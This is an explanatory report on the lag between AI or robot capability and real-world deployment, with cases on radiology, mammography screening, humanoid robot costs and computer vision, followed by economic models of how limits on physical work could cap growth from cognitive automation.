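The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the talk, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic task without human help from his advice to stop training radiologists, in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*. The advice also depended on how hospitals work and how many scans patients would need, which were outside Hinton's expertise. Hinton has since said that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and misjudged the speed of change, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he summarised his forecast as radiologists no longer reading scans after about five years. That narrower version was also wrong about what hospitals would do.

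The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. A recruitment site counted 7,469 vacancies in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days.

AI may save labour even though employment of radiologists rose, because demand for scans rose too. American radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The population was ageing, more people had health insurance, and AI tools had made scans faster and cheaper to produce.

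Hospitals have had many AI imaging tools to choose from. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI-enabled medical device in 1995 and had authorised about 1,450 by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). More than three quarters are for radiology. About a quarter of American hospitals used AI imaging tools in 2022, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). Using a different survey, Richwine, Everson and Nong found that 55% used AI to help interpret images by 2025 (*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 2026).

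These shares measure access, since a hospital counts as a user even if it has one tool for one kind of scan. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* gives a better idea of how much work the tools do. Every radiology department in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) responded, and 58% used AI for interpreting images. Of those, nearly three quarters said AI had not changed their workload, 13% said their workload had fallen and 15% said it had risen. So fewer than 8% of all departments reported that AI had reduced their workload. The College campaigns for more radiologists, so it has some interest in a low figure, and some departments had only just installed their tools, but the result agrees with the American job market.

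### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The strongest evidence that AI can save radiologists' time comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the first, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray), as is usual in Europe. In the second, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas in the higher-scoring images.

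The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026).

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists | Difference in rate or total (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
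| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 29% more (9% to 51% more) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 | 8% more (1% fewer to 17% more) |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 12% fewer (35% fewer to 18% more) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44% fewer |

Interval cancers are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They are often aggressive, so their rate is an important test of whether screening misses dangerous tumours. The researchers aimed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it, and the upper end of the confidence interval, 18%, falls just inside that limit. A press release published by ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), calls the 12% difference a reduction. Chance could easily explain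 a difference of that size, so the trial supports only the claim that AI was not much worse.

Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared over the next two years, which makes the extra detections harder to interpret. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial was also limited to one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

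Most of the labour saving came from dropping the second reader. Radiologists read each woman's mammogram 2.07 times on average in the standard group and 1.15 times in the AI group. Outside European breast screening, one radiologist usually reads each scan, so there is no second reading to drop. This helps explain why AI cut readings by 44% in Sweden but made so little difference to most British departments.

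### When software matched radiologists

MASAI can't establish a capability date, because a radiologist read every mammogram. A second Swedish study comes closer because it tested AI on its own. Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and her colleagues reported in September 2023 that AI alone performed on a par with two radiologists on screening mammograms, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. The capability date for this task therefore lies between April 2021, when MASAI began using software that later proved good enough to support a single reader, and September 2023. That range is within Hinton's ten-year limit, at least for this kind of scan.

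There is no date at which AI became capable of radiology as a whole. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only three of 1,357 authorised devices had been tested for their effect on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. A device can be accurate without such a test, but its authorisation is weak evidence that it could replace a doctor.

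### What a reading costs

Suppliers of imaging software publish few prices, and there is no price series for calculating a yearly decline or a learning rate. We can still estimate how low the price would have to be for the software to be deployed.

A British consultant radiologist earns roughly £120,000 a year, or about £65 an hour, judging by the College's comparison of spending with salaries. If reading a mammogram takes one minute, each reading costs about £1.10. The MASAI procedure saved 0.92 readings per woman, so the savings in reading time would cover the software if it cost less than about £1 per woman. The computing probably costs a few pence at most, but the licence, installation and monitoring could easily cost more than £1 per woman in a small programme. The software may well have been saving large European programmes money by 2023, but Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says its cost-effectiveness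 still needs study.

The calculation for other scans depends on whether a doctor still has to read them. An American radiologist earning $571,000 costs about $317 an hour. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, used to read 150 to 200 scans in a night shift. If the shift lasted ten hours, each reading would cost $16 to $21 at today's average pay. A buyer could pay almost that much for software that replaced the doctor and still break even. Chang's company, Rad AI, sells software that writes the conclusions of radiologists' reports, which he says saves close to an hour per shift. At the same pace, the time saved is worth about $2 a scan.

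As long as a doctor reads every scan, even free software can save only the time it takes off the reading. If the doctor spends that time checking the software's output, it saves nothing. In a November 2025 poll of 212 people by the market-research firm Black Book, about three in four imaging leaders saw no clear financial return from AI. The poll is weak evidence, but its result is what one would expect if hospitals were buying software on top of a full reading.

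Hospitals had a reason to look for substitutes. The NHS paid private companies £241 million to read scans in 2025, twice as much as in 2021, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*. If software could have taken over those readings, it might have saved the NHS money even with an expensive licence.

### Why a doctor still reads the scan

Payment rules are the clearest obstacle in the United States. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that left the reading to software would save perhaps $20 of a doctor's time but lose the payment, however little the software cost. Germany's screening programme requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based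 mammography screening*, so German clinics could not simply copy the Swedish procedure.

Liability is another reason to keep a doctor involved. If a doctor misses a tumour, the patient knows whom to hold responsible, but it is unclear who would answer for a mistake by software working alone. A doctor who signs the report has good reason to check all of the software's findings. One British radiologist told the College that AI slowed acute stroke reports, because it was often wrong and doctors then had to explain why in the report. It is hard to say how much of the delay comes from liability, since payment rules would keep a doctor involved anyway.

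FDA clearance has been a fairly low barrier. By the end of 2025, 1,376 of 1,430 devices had come through a streamlined route, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. This route requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which is easier for another narrow assistant than for a replacement for the radiologist. Clearance can also slow improvement because a significant change to a device generally needs a new submission, though a 2022 law lets makers get some planned changes approved in advance. Trials cause a longer delay. The final results of the MASAI trial, published in January 2026, describe software that was already in use in April 2021.

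Most of these tools also do only a small part of a reading. The most common uses in a 2020 survey of American radiologists were finding bleeding in the skull, blood clots in the lungs and abnormalities in mammograms, according to Radiology Business. A patient sent for a chest scan because of a suspected clot may also have a tumour or a broken rib, which the radiologist has to report too, so even a tool that finds clots perfectly doesn't remove the need to look at the whole scan.

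Accuracy can fall when a hospital's scanners or patients differ from those in the software's training data. Researchers at the American College of Radiology, who ran the 2020 survey, listed inconsistent performance, lost productivity and lack of payment among the reasons for modest use. Testing the software locally would help, but Pew found that few hospitals did so comprehensively in 2022. AuntMinnieEurope's *Which radiology AI tools are the Dutch using clinically?* reports that departments in the Netherlands named cost and IT problems as the main obstacles. Lång, by contrast, calls adding the software to existing systems "a rather low bar".

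Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. British consultant radiologists spend 48% of their time reporting on scans, 16% discussing patients in meetings with other specialists and 10% advising the doctors who refer patients to them. If AI cut all reporting work by 44%, the same reduction as in the Swedish trial, it would free about 21% of their time. The UK has 32% fewer radiologists than it needs, so even this would leave a shortfall of about 14%. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists could therefore have been wrong even if AI had spread quickly.

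AI that doctors must check can still save a lot of work if checking is easy. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, 81% of British cancer centres use software that outlines tumours and organs before radiotherapy, and 76% of those say it reduces their workload. A specialist can see fairly quickly whether an outline follows the edge of an organ, but she has to read a scan herself to confirm that software has missed nothing on it.

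### Reading without a doctor

Some software already gives a diagnosis by itself. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) includes LumineticsCore among the landmark clearances. LumineticsCore examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, and in 2018 the FDA authorised it to give a result without a specialist's interpretation. So the regulator will accept software working alone, at least when it answers one question about one kind of image in patients already diagnosed with diabetes.

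General-purpose models could in principle solve the problem of narrow tools, since one model can answer many questions about an image. But the FDA does not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI by June 2026. It has since asked for comments on how to regulate such devices (FDA), and some people have proposed treating them more like health care providers than equipment. Better scores on image-reading tests will therefore do little to speed their deployment in American hospitals until the FDA decides how makers can get them authorised.

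For now, generative AI may be more useful for paperwork. Only 11% of British radiology departments use AI to draft reports, but 24% of those say it has reduced their workload, the highest share for any use in the census.

If the deployment date is when AI replaces 10% of radiologists' readings, parts of Sweden have probably reached it for mammograms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says many Swedish regions have begun using AI-supported screening. A region that copied the MASAI procedure would pass 10% at once. The lag between capability and deployment there was five years or less. Most other types of scan have neither a capability date nor a deployment date, so the ten years since Hinton's forecast do not measure a deployment lag. They do show that a digital task can go a decade without the automation that experts expect, even when the software costs very little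 to run.

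## How well cost declines predict the lag across the cases

Deployment lags have so far mostly been shorter for digital work than for physical work, as the difference in price declines would suggest. But the price decline explains little of any single lag, because several of these systems probably cost less than a person by the time they were good enough to use. The table lists the rates and dates for the seven cases, with separate rows for parts and tasks that have their own figures.

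| Case | Price decline per year | Learning rate | Capability date | Break-even date | Deployment date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms | 5% | 33–42% | 1961, unloading castings | About 1990–2000, spot welding | About 2015, 10% of automatable factory tasks |
| Lidar | 50% | 37% | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Robot joints | 11–28%, forecast for some parts | Unknown | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
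| Humanoids | 36–46% | 11% | Not reached | Unknown | Not reached |
| Robotaxis | 25%, one operator's vehicles | Unknown | October 2020 | Unknown, possibly passed | Not reached; about 1% of US ride-hailing trips, with a threshold of 10% |
| Language-model tokens | 80–92% | 38–54% | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Software, whole tasks | As for tokens | As for tokens | May–November 2025 | Same months, on token costs | By April 2026 at one company, 90% of code changes |
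| Other office work | As for tokens | As for tokens | Unknown | Unknown | Not reached; threshold of 10% of tasks |
| Medical imaging, mammograms | Unknown | Unknown | April 2021–September 2023 | Possibly by 2023 in large European programmes | Probably by 2026 in parts of Sweden, 10% of readings |

For arms, lidar and tokens, yearly declines differ much more than learning rates because output doubled at such different speeds.

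### Crossing times and observed lags

The next table applies the crossing-time formula, assuming that each system costs ten times as much as a person on its capability date and that wages stay the same.

| Case | Yearly decline | Predicted wait for break-even | Observed deployment lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms | 5% | 45 years | Up to 54 years |
| Robotaxis | 25% | 8 years | Over 6 years so far |
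| Humanoids | 46% | 3.7 years | No capability date yet |
| Software, whole tasks | 5- to 10-fold | 1 to 1.4 years | 5 to 11 months at one company |
| Other office work | 5- to 10-fold | 1 to 1.4 years | About 4 years so far, counted from ChatGPT's launch |
| Mammograms | Unknown | No prediction | Up to 5 years in parts of Sweden |

The predictions seem to fit the cases other than office work, but they assume that the technology starts at ten times the cost of human labor, which is wrong for at least one of those cases. At the software company that tried to double its output, tokens started at about a tenth of the cost of a developer's time, so the formula should predict no wait. Waymo's cars may also cost less per ride than a human driver today, although they may have cost much more in 2020.

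A starting cost ten times that of a worker is more plausible for robot arms. If we extrapolate the 2015 costs of spot welding back to 1961, a robot would have cost between 4 and 15 times as much as a worker, depending on how fast system costs fell. Even so, the match between 45 and 54 years is partly luck, because the formula leaves out the 15 to 25 years between when welding robots broke even and when robots did 10% of automatable factory tasks. General Motors also put a robot to work on hot castings in 1961, presumably because it was already worth the money for such an unpleasant job.

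Two comparisons within the cases are more informative than the table. Programmers and other office workers use the same models at the same token prices, so the price decline can't explain why their lags differ by years. Among robotaxi developers, who were all automating the same job, Cruise and Tesla used cheaper cars than Waymo, but neither built a large driverless service sooner.

Price had a clearer effect on the adoption of robot arms, since the Japanese industries where prices fell further adopted more of them. The arms could already do the work by then, and for many factories, buying one was presumably close to paying off.

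Seven cases chosen because they have data or are well known can't establish a general rule. Only five tasks have a measured lag or a lower limit for one: factory work with robot arms, taxi driving, programming, other office work and reading mammograms. The two physical tasks have the longest lags so far, but two tasks picked at random from the five would have the two longest lags one time in ten. Recent cases can also show only short lags, because a system that became capable in 2025 has either spread within about a year or has no deployment date yet, whereas robot arms have had six decades. The deployment dates also differ in scope, since one covers a single company and another covers factories worldwide.

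The sample also can't separate the effect of price from that of other differences between software and machines, because it has no digital task whose price fell slowly and no robot that was ready to work while its price fell tenfold a year. It includes no technology that the whole industry gave up on, so it can't show how often a technology is never deployed.

### What a humanoid costs per hour

Hardware prices don't seem to be what delays robots. A humanoid bought for $25,000, about the average price of Unitree's in 2025, costs $1.67 an hour if it works for 15,000 hours, or about 14 hours a day for three years. That excludes upkeep, supervision, computing and failures. An American factory worker costs perhaps $25 an hour.

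A slow robot needs more hours to do the same job, and someone has to deal with its failures. The cost of doing what a person does in an hour is roughly

cost = (P/N + u)/s + n(1 − q)f

where P is the robot's price, N is the number of hours it works in its lifetime and u is the hourly cost of upkeep, supervision and computing. Its speed s is a fraction of a person's, n is the number of items a person handles in an hour, q is the robot's success rate and f is the cost of each failure.

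The table applies this to sorting 500 packages an hour, assuming that u is zero and that each failure takes three minutes of a worker's time, which costs $1.25.

| Working hours | Speed compared with a person | Success rate | Purchase cost | Cost of failures | Total per human hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | Same | 99.9% | $1.67 | $0.63 | $2.29 |
| 15,000 | 4 times slower | 99.9% | $6.67 | $0.63 | $7.29 |
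| 15,000 | 4 times slower | 99% | $6.67 | $6.25 | $12.92 |
| 15,000 | 4 times slower | 95% | $6.67 | $31.25 | $37.92 |
| 5,000 | Same | 99% | $5.00 | $6.25 | $11.25 |
| 5,000 | 4 times slower | 99% | $20.00 | $6.25 | $26.25 |

At a 95% success rate, failures alone cost more than the worker, so even a free robot would lose money. Each percentage point of reliability is worth $6.25, nearly four times the purchase cost of a robot that works at human speed. For a robot four times slower, one point is worth almost as much as eliminating the purchase cost.

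Price can matter more than reliability in slower jobs where mistakes do little harm. If a person handles only 20 items an hour and a failure still costs $1.25, cutting the failure rate by one percentage point saves just 25 cents an hour, and halving the robot's price saves more. But if each failure ruins a $100 product, the same improvement saves $20 an hour. Working hours can matter as much as price, since a robot that works for 15,000 hours instead of 5,000 lowers its cost per hour as much as a two-thirds price cut would.

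Supervision can also cancel the savings. Four robots that each work at a quarter of human speed do the work of one person. If someone has to watch them full-time, the employer saves nothing, even if the hardware is free.

The market-research firm IDTechEx takes a similar view in EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*. It expects the average price of a humanoid to fall from $114,700 in 2024 to about $37,000 in 2030, or 17% a year. Heavily used robots could then cost less than $5 an hour to operate, but IDTechEx considers the value of the work they actually do the main bottleneck. It also estimates that a heavily used humanoid could pay for itself within about six months in 2026. If the price falls at a steady rate, it will be about $79,000 that year, and the robot would have to save about $157,000 a year, the cost of about three full-time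 workers at $25 an hour. Humanoids have not yet proved reliable enough to replace even one worker in most jobs.

A robot's software can become cheaper as fast as other digital products, but its body does not. Suppose the computing for the $1.67-an-hour robot costs another $2 an hour and that this cost falls fivefold a year, while the body becomes 25% cheaper a year. After two years, the computing costs 8 cents an hour and the body 94 cents. The total has fallen by 72%, but after that it can fall only slightly faster than the cost of the body. The maker can also send better software to robots it has already sold. Tesla has hoped to do this with its cars since 2016, and its experience shows that owners can wait many years.

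### A forecast for computer vision

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early formal attempt to use cost declines to predict when computer vision, AI that interprets images, would be deployed. They identified 420 visual tasks, such as checking products for defects, in a US government database of occupations. They asked people who knew each job how accurate the work had to be, estimated the cost of a system that accurate, and compared that cost with the wages an employer would save.

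The study's example of a small bakery shows why automating a task often costs more than it saves. Five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, so a system that did this for them would save $14,000 a year. The study's standard engineering costs are $1.765 million to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Over five years, with future costs and savings discounted at 5% a year, the engineering alone would cost 45 times what the bakery saved.

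The bakery would wait 36 years to break even if costs fell 10% a year, 17 years at 20% and five and a half years at 50%, according to the crossing-time formula. It could also share the system with 44 similar bakeries and break even immediately, if we ignore the cost of data, computing and cameras. The number of users can therefore affect break-even as much as decades of falling costs.

Svanberg and colleagues found that American businesses could save money by automating only 23% of visual work, measured by pay. If one system per task could serve the whole economy, the share would be 88%. Cheaper computing made little difference. Even with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share for individual firms rose only to 49%, because many firms do too little of any one task for automation to save money.

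The study then simulated future cost declines. If the cost of a whole system fell by 50% a year, machines would be cheaper for half the visual tasks by 2026. If it fell by 10% a year, they would be cheaper for less than half even in 2042. These break-even dates are also adoption dates only if firms automate each task in the year it becomes worthwhile, which the study assumes when it estimates job losses.

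European adoption data allow a partial check. According to IEU Monitoring, 2.2% of EU businesses used image recognition in 2023. The share using any AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025 (data.europa.eu). The four most common uses in 2025 ranged from 7.2% to 11.8% of businesses, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). Image recognition was not among them, so its share was probably below 7.2%.

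If half of visual tasks had become cheaper to automate than to have workers do by 2026, adoption lagged far behind break-even. But nobody seems to have measured whether system costs fell by 50% a year, so the low adoption could mean that costs fell more slowly. Counting firms also understates adoption as a share of work, because large firms adopt first. *AI and Scale* (Li, Qiu and Thompson, 2025) projects that 23% of American firms will use computer vision by 2035, and that these firms will employ 60% of workers.

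The original study probably overstated the wait by assuming that firms would have to adapt a general model to each task. It assumed this partly because it expected progress in such models to slow. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that results on many AI benchmarks have improved faster in recent years. A small firm can also rent a working general language model and avoid most of the engineering cost that stopped the bakery. Svanberg and colleagues accept that language models transfer between tasks more easily than vision models do.

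*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, drops the assumption that a firm must automate a task fully or not at all. Each firm in its model chooses how accurate its system should be. Good accuracy is often cheap, but the last few percentage points can cost many times as much as all the earlier ones. So firms often save the most by automating part of a task and leaving people to do the rest. The study finds that automation is worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for visual work when each firm builds its own system. If partial automation stays cheapest in the long run, as Li and colleagues expect, AI may never do nearly all of the work in some tasks.

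### Copying and manufacturing

A developer can offer a new language model to millions of people in a day, while a robot maker has to build every machine. This difference helps explain why robotaxis provide so few trips even though Waymo's software works. It doesn't explain the delays in offices and hospitals, which could have had as many copies of the software as they wanted.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that people often mistake access for use. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they report that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. They compare this with the internet in the 1990s, when people waited for computers and connections to become cheaper and meanwhile learned to use the internet at work or at a friend's house. People don't have to wait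 for access to AI, but they still have to learn to use it, so Narayanan and Kapoor think instant access has sped up AI's spread only slightly.

Their example also supports the opposite view. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT started to choose automatically when to use a reasoning model, and use of these models rose sharply. One change to the product reached all its users at once. A robot maker can also update the software on all its robots at once, but a software update can't fix a weak gearbox or add a hand.

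Digital AI also has physical limits, because every running copy of a model needs chips, memory and electricity. The chips must hold the whole model in memory, along with the text it is processing for each user. DeepSeek-V3, for example, must keep all 671 billion parameters in memory, though it uses only a small fraction of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, that takes 671 gigabytes, so providers usually spread such a model over several chips. At larger scales, power is also a constraint, because new power plants and grid connections take years to build. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a million chips need 1.5 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor supplies.

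These limits still allow much faster growth than robot makers can usually manage. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI hardware has grown 2.5-fold a year and that each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing as the year before. Better algorithms add at least a threefold gain each year. If spending stopped growing, the computing cost of a fixed job would still fall at least fourfold a year, and a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 worth in six years. A company with a constant budget could therefore run four times as many copies of a model each year, whereas the world's stock of robot arms takes seven years to double.

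The fourfold figure applies to what AI can already do. Newer models may need much more computing, and developers may use a large share of new chips for research instead of serving customers. A resulting shortage would raise prices or force providers to ration their best models. It would probably limit how much work AI does more than it would delay the first firms to use it. Robots need chips too, so a shortage would also slow their deployment.

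### Training data

Language models learned from a huge amount of text that people had already written, but robots have no comparable record of how people grip, push and balance things. This probably explains much of why humanoids still lack a capability date, but it explains less about the deployment lag, which starts only after that date.

The need for data can lengthen the lag if a system has to learn each new setting separately. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an account of Narayanan and Kapoor's work, compares Waymo with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo had to test each stage on real roads, where it could not speed up data collection in the same way. Its careful expansion from one city to the next after 2020 fits this explanation.

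However, some office work has the same problem. Employees often know how their company does things without having written it down, and firms keep other information secret. Svanberg and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wanted software to identify its parts from customers' photos of broken ones. A general model is unlikely to have been trained on enough images of that company's parts to do this. Data availability may therefore separate programming, which has vast public archives of code, from other office work as well as from robotics.

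People who expect rapid progress argue that AI could learn general skills in one area and use them in others with little new data. An AI that became extremely good at programming, for instance, might also get better at planning other kinds of work. Robotics research gives this argument limited support, since general robot models still need task-specific data for hard tasks.

### The cost of errors

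The harm that errors cause predicts the order of the cases better than the price decline does. Code comes first because software can test it easily before customers use it, and a programmer can undo a bad change in minutes. Robots already fold towels and pick warehouse goods for paying customers. Driving and medical diagnosis have needed years of testing because nobody can undo a car crash or a missed tumour. The order therefore doesn't follow the divide between digital and physical work, since reading scans is digital but has taken longer to deploy than folding towels.

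Testing can't always be rushed. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool the medical-records company Epic made to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital that has been through this will want much more evidence before it trusts the next system.

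The explanation is weaker once a system has been shown to work, since Waymo is now limited mainly by the size of its fleet. Some businesses may also accept risks that others avoid. Second Thoughts suggests that start-ups could ignore rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, and take customers from more careful competitors. Payment rules make that harder in American radiology.

### Reorganising work

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* gives the fullest argument that organisations, rather than prices, determine how quickly AI is deployed. The essay divides progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make good use of them. Developers need feedback from later stages to improve earlier ones, so a slow stage delays the others. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform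 the economy over decades, as electricity did.

The essay supports this with an estimate that, in August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The essay also argues that exams and benchmarks favour what language models do well, such as recalling facts, and leave out much of what a lawyer or programmer does. If so, part of the apparent lag in office work is not a lag, because the models could not yet do the whole job.

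Earlier technologies offer some support. Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* points out that steam, electricity and personal computers took decades to have large effects because firms had to reorganise their work and invest in other equipment. Of the seven cases, office work fits this pattern best, because few firms have redesigned their work around AI.

The main disagreement is whether more capable AI would remove these obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor say it would not, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the delay in replacing it is clearly costly. More capable AI would not by itself change the rules, budgets and responsibilities that keep the old system in place.

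The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, rejects this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to overcome such limits. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that slow effects at first would not prove that AI will keep following the path of earlier technologies. Second Thoughts suggests that AI could adapt itself to existing jobs, so employers would not have to redesign them.

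The seven cases can't settle this, because none of them involves AI that improves itself without human help. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view is more likely to be wrong if developers build such AI. Their explanation is also hard to test, since one can blame almost any delay on organisations afterwards. They decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, though they say that 2027 will look much like 2025.

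New firms could provide a better test, because they have no old procedures to change. At the software company, AI raised output much more in newer codebases than in older ones, so starting fresh may help. If firms founded since 2025 automate much more of their work than older competitors with the same models and token prices, the need to reorganise is probably a major cause of the delay. If they automate no more than their competitors, the cause is more likely to be the models or the cost of checking their output.

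## What a gap between cognitive and physical automation implies for takeoff

If machines learn to do cognitive work long before physical work, AI might transform research and office work years before it greatly increases what the world produces. Capability takeoff depends mainly on research that people and AI systems do on computers, while impact takeoff also depends on factories, farms, hospitals and building sites.

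Some economists expect a long delay because physical work limits how much cheap intelligence can add to output. Others argue that cheap intelligence would soon speed up physical work too, first by directing human workers and then by building robots.

### How physical work could limit growth

Kording and Marinescu model an economy with an intelligence sector and a physical sector. Intelligence work is any work people could do remotely. Physical work has to happen in a particular place, so it includes skilled jobs such as surgery and classroom teaching. Most products need both kinds of work. AI could write excellent lessons, for example, but someone would still have to teach them and keep order in the classroom.

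Total output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where P is physical production, I is intelligence production and τ is the weight of the physical sector. As in the formula for software output, σ (the elasticity of substitution) measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes

Y = 2PI / (P + I)

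If P and I both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling intelligence raises output to 1.33, a tenfold increase to 1.82 and a hundredfold increase to 1.98. Even unlimited intelligence can't push output above 2 unless physical production grows.

The model therefore allows very fast growth, but only briefly. If intelligence grew tenfold a year, output would rise by 82% in the first year, 9% in the second and 1% in the third. After that, output could grow only about as fast as physical production. Kording and Marinescu note that American capital input, which includes machines and buildings, grew 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024.

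Physical production could grow, because people who lost office jobs could do physical work instead. Kording and Marinescu count work as physical if it requires people to use their feet or legs, and about 30% of American workers have such jobs. If everyone else joined them, physical labour would more than triple, though output would rise by less without more machines. In the model's main simulation, wages rise at first, then fall as displaced workers crowd into the physical sector.

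The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6 as their main value, which would raise the ceiling in the equal-weights example from 2 to 2.8. At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no ceiling. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly, so Kording and Marinescu use an estimate of how easily American manufacturers can substitute machines for workers.

Their evidence that the returns to intelligence level off is suggestive at best. Computers and the internet added at most about one percentage point to annual growth at their peak, and economy-wide studies have found small gains from chatbots. But slow deployment would also produce small gains, so the results so far can't show how large the gains would be if firms reorganised their work around AI.

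### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that has many tasks instead of two sectors. Each task can be done by a person or a machine, but the economy needs every task done. The tasks that improve most slowly are "weak links", because they limit the value of everything else. For example, a factory with perfect software can't produce anything if its wiring fails and nobody can repair it.

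Suppose machines became infinitely productive at a group of tasks that now accounts for a share s of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. If nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ / (1 − σ))

Kording and Marinescu's ceiling with equal weights is the case where s is one half. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. The table shows the gain from automating much larger shares.

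| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if s is one third | Gain if s is one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 183% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive labour receives a third of GDP. The January version of their paper used an elasticity of 0.5, which gave a 50% gain from automating all of that labour. The March version uses 0.3 and gives 18%, slightly below the formula's exact result. A blogger who attended a talk by Jones that summer reports that Jones now uses 0.2, which would give 11%. The method is sound, but its main result has changed several-fold with the elasticity, which economists can estimate only roughly.

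Even the larger gain would raise the level of output once, without permanently increasing growth. If the 50% gain arrived over ten years, it would add about four percentage points to annual growth, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but far from explosive.

The last few tasks to be automated matter most in this model. At an elasticity of 0.3, making machines infinitely productive at 95% of tasks would raise output only 3.6-fold. If machines could also do the remaining 5%, output would no longer depend on human labour, and growth could accelerate without limit. So if the last tasks are physical, explosive growth can't happen until robots can do them, however good AI becomes at everything else.

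Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens when automation produces new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation, using two rates of progress. In American business since 1950, machines' productivity at the tasks they do has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If that continues, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with steady growth. In the computer industry, the difference was 9.5 points. If machines throughout the economy improved that fast, growth would approach 10% a year by 2040 and income would become infinite before 2060, unless people always had to do some essential tasks. Infinite income means only that the model has broken down. Updated simulations in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) raise the 2040 growth rate to 13%.

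Robot-arm prices have fallen about 5% a year, or 11% after adjusting for quality, close to the two rates in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Language-model prices have fallen much faster than either. These declines suggest that the two rates are not the extremes Jones and Tonetti consider them to be. But a cheaper arm can't necessarily do more kinds of work, so falling prices alone would not remove the weak links.

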